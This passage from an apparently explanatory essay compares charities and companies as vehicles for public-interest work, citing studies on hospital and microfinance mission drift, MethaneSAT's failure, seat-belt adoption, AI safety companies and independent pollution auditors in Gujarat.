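Two years later, some politicians and commentators attacked the RNLI for rescuing migrants in the English Channel. It defended the rescues, and online donations rose from about £7,000 a day to more than £200,000. Its thousands of small donors, many of whom approved of the rescues, couldn't easily have changed its policy, whereas a single large customer might have been able to. But sea rescue is unusually easy to admire, and few people will leave a bequest to the maintainers of an encryption library.

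A project with loyal donors can still fail for technical reasons. The Environmental Defense Fund, an American charity, raised money for MethaneSAT, an $88 million satellite that measured methane leaking from oil and gas fields. Methane is a powerful greenhouse gas, and the charity planned to publish the data for free so that anyone could see which regions leaked most. MethaneSAT reached orbit in March 2024. Controllers lost contact with it in June 2025, about 15 months into a planned five-year mission, and later found that it had lost power.

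The charity had only one satellite and no sales to pay for another. Nobody had pressed it to sell the data or to spare oil companies embarrassment. Planet Labs, which earns most of its money from defence and intelligence, has enough satellites to keep working if it loses one. It also built Tanager-1, launched in 2024, in partnership with Carbon Mapper, a non-profit that publishes data on methane leaks. Donors helped pay for the project, and Planet can sell other data from the satellite. Such a partnership may be more reliable than a charity working alone, as long as the contract keeps the leak data public.

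### How common is mission drift?

Hospitals offer unusually good evidence, because non-profit and for-profit ones do the same work side by side. In a 2000 study, the economist Mark Duggan found that when California began paying hospitals extra for treating a large share of poor patients, non-profit hospitals responded as strongly as for-profit ones. Both attracted poor patients whose care the government paid for, and left most of the uninsured to public hospitals. The non-profits saved most of the extra revenue and did not use it to improve care.

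A 2014 study by Karen Joynt and co-authors compared 237 hospitals that became for-profit with 631 similar ones that did not. The converted hospitals' finances improved more, with no detectable effect on death rates or on the share of patients who were poor. This is reassuring about conversion but less so about non-profits, which may have changed little because they already behaved much like businesses.

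Organisations founded for a public purpose can keep to it. Microfinance organisations lend small sums to poor people, so larger loans may mean they are turning to richer customers. Roy Mersland and Øystein Strøm (2010) used 11 years of data on lenders in 74 countries and found no general rise in loan size, though loans tended to grow where lenders' costs or profits per customer rose. Loan size is an imperfect measure of drift, since a successful borrower may also want more money for a growing business.

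Resisting commercial pressure has drawbacks too. Julie Battilana and co-authors (2015) used data from 2003 to 2007 to study French companies that hire long-term unemployed people and prepare them for ordinary jobs. Companies whose founders had put the social goal first did more to help workers into jobs, but they were also less productive, which offset part of the benefit. In the case studies, companies coped better when they gave social and commercial work to different staff and had them negotiate regularly. OpenAI's boards, by contrast, overlap, so the same people have to represent both social and commercial interests.

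### Can safety companies spread protection fastest?

Some founders of AI safety companies argue that charities are too slow. Investors can give a promising company more money in one funding round than a large safety funder gives away in a year. A hospital manager who has never read a paper on AI risk may still buy software that blocks attacks on the hospital's chatbot. Sales show whether a tool is useful, while a team funded by grants can spend years on something nobody adopts. Once a safety product is on the market, a government can require companies to use it.

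Seat belts support part of this argument. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959 and let other carmakers use the patent for free. A charity would have struggled to put belts into so many cars. But most Americans still did not wear one in the early 1980s. States then began to require it, and those laws led many more people to wear them.

Critics reply that safety companies rarely keep safety first. Investors may push them toward whatever sells, and AI developers may take better safety tools as a reason to move faster, as the companies do in Gan's model. Anthropic's founders wanted to make AI safer, and the company is now a leading competitor in the AI race. Supporters answer that there are too few examples to establish a pattern, and that non-profit researchers also have bad incentives, such as pleasing a funder or publishing in a prestigious journal. Both points are fair, but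 a wasted grant usually does less harm than a company that speeds up a dangerous race.

Revenue supports an organisation's mission when the buyer suffers from the harm the product is meant to prevent and can tell whether the product works. A bank that buys fraud detection, for example, wants the best it can get. Revenue and mission conflict when the buyer benefits from weak protection. Suppose a company charges $1 million to test AI models before release, and each failed test costs the developer $20 million in delay. A developer who can choose the tester has reason to pick a lenient one. An insurer that would have to pay for an accident would also buy the testing, but it has reason to pick a strict tester.

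Esther Duflo and co-authors (2013) ran an experiment on pollution audits at 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a randomly selected group, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and their factories cut pollution. The auditors were still commercial firms, but they no longer depended on the factories for their next contract.
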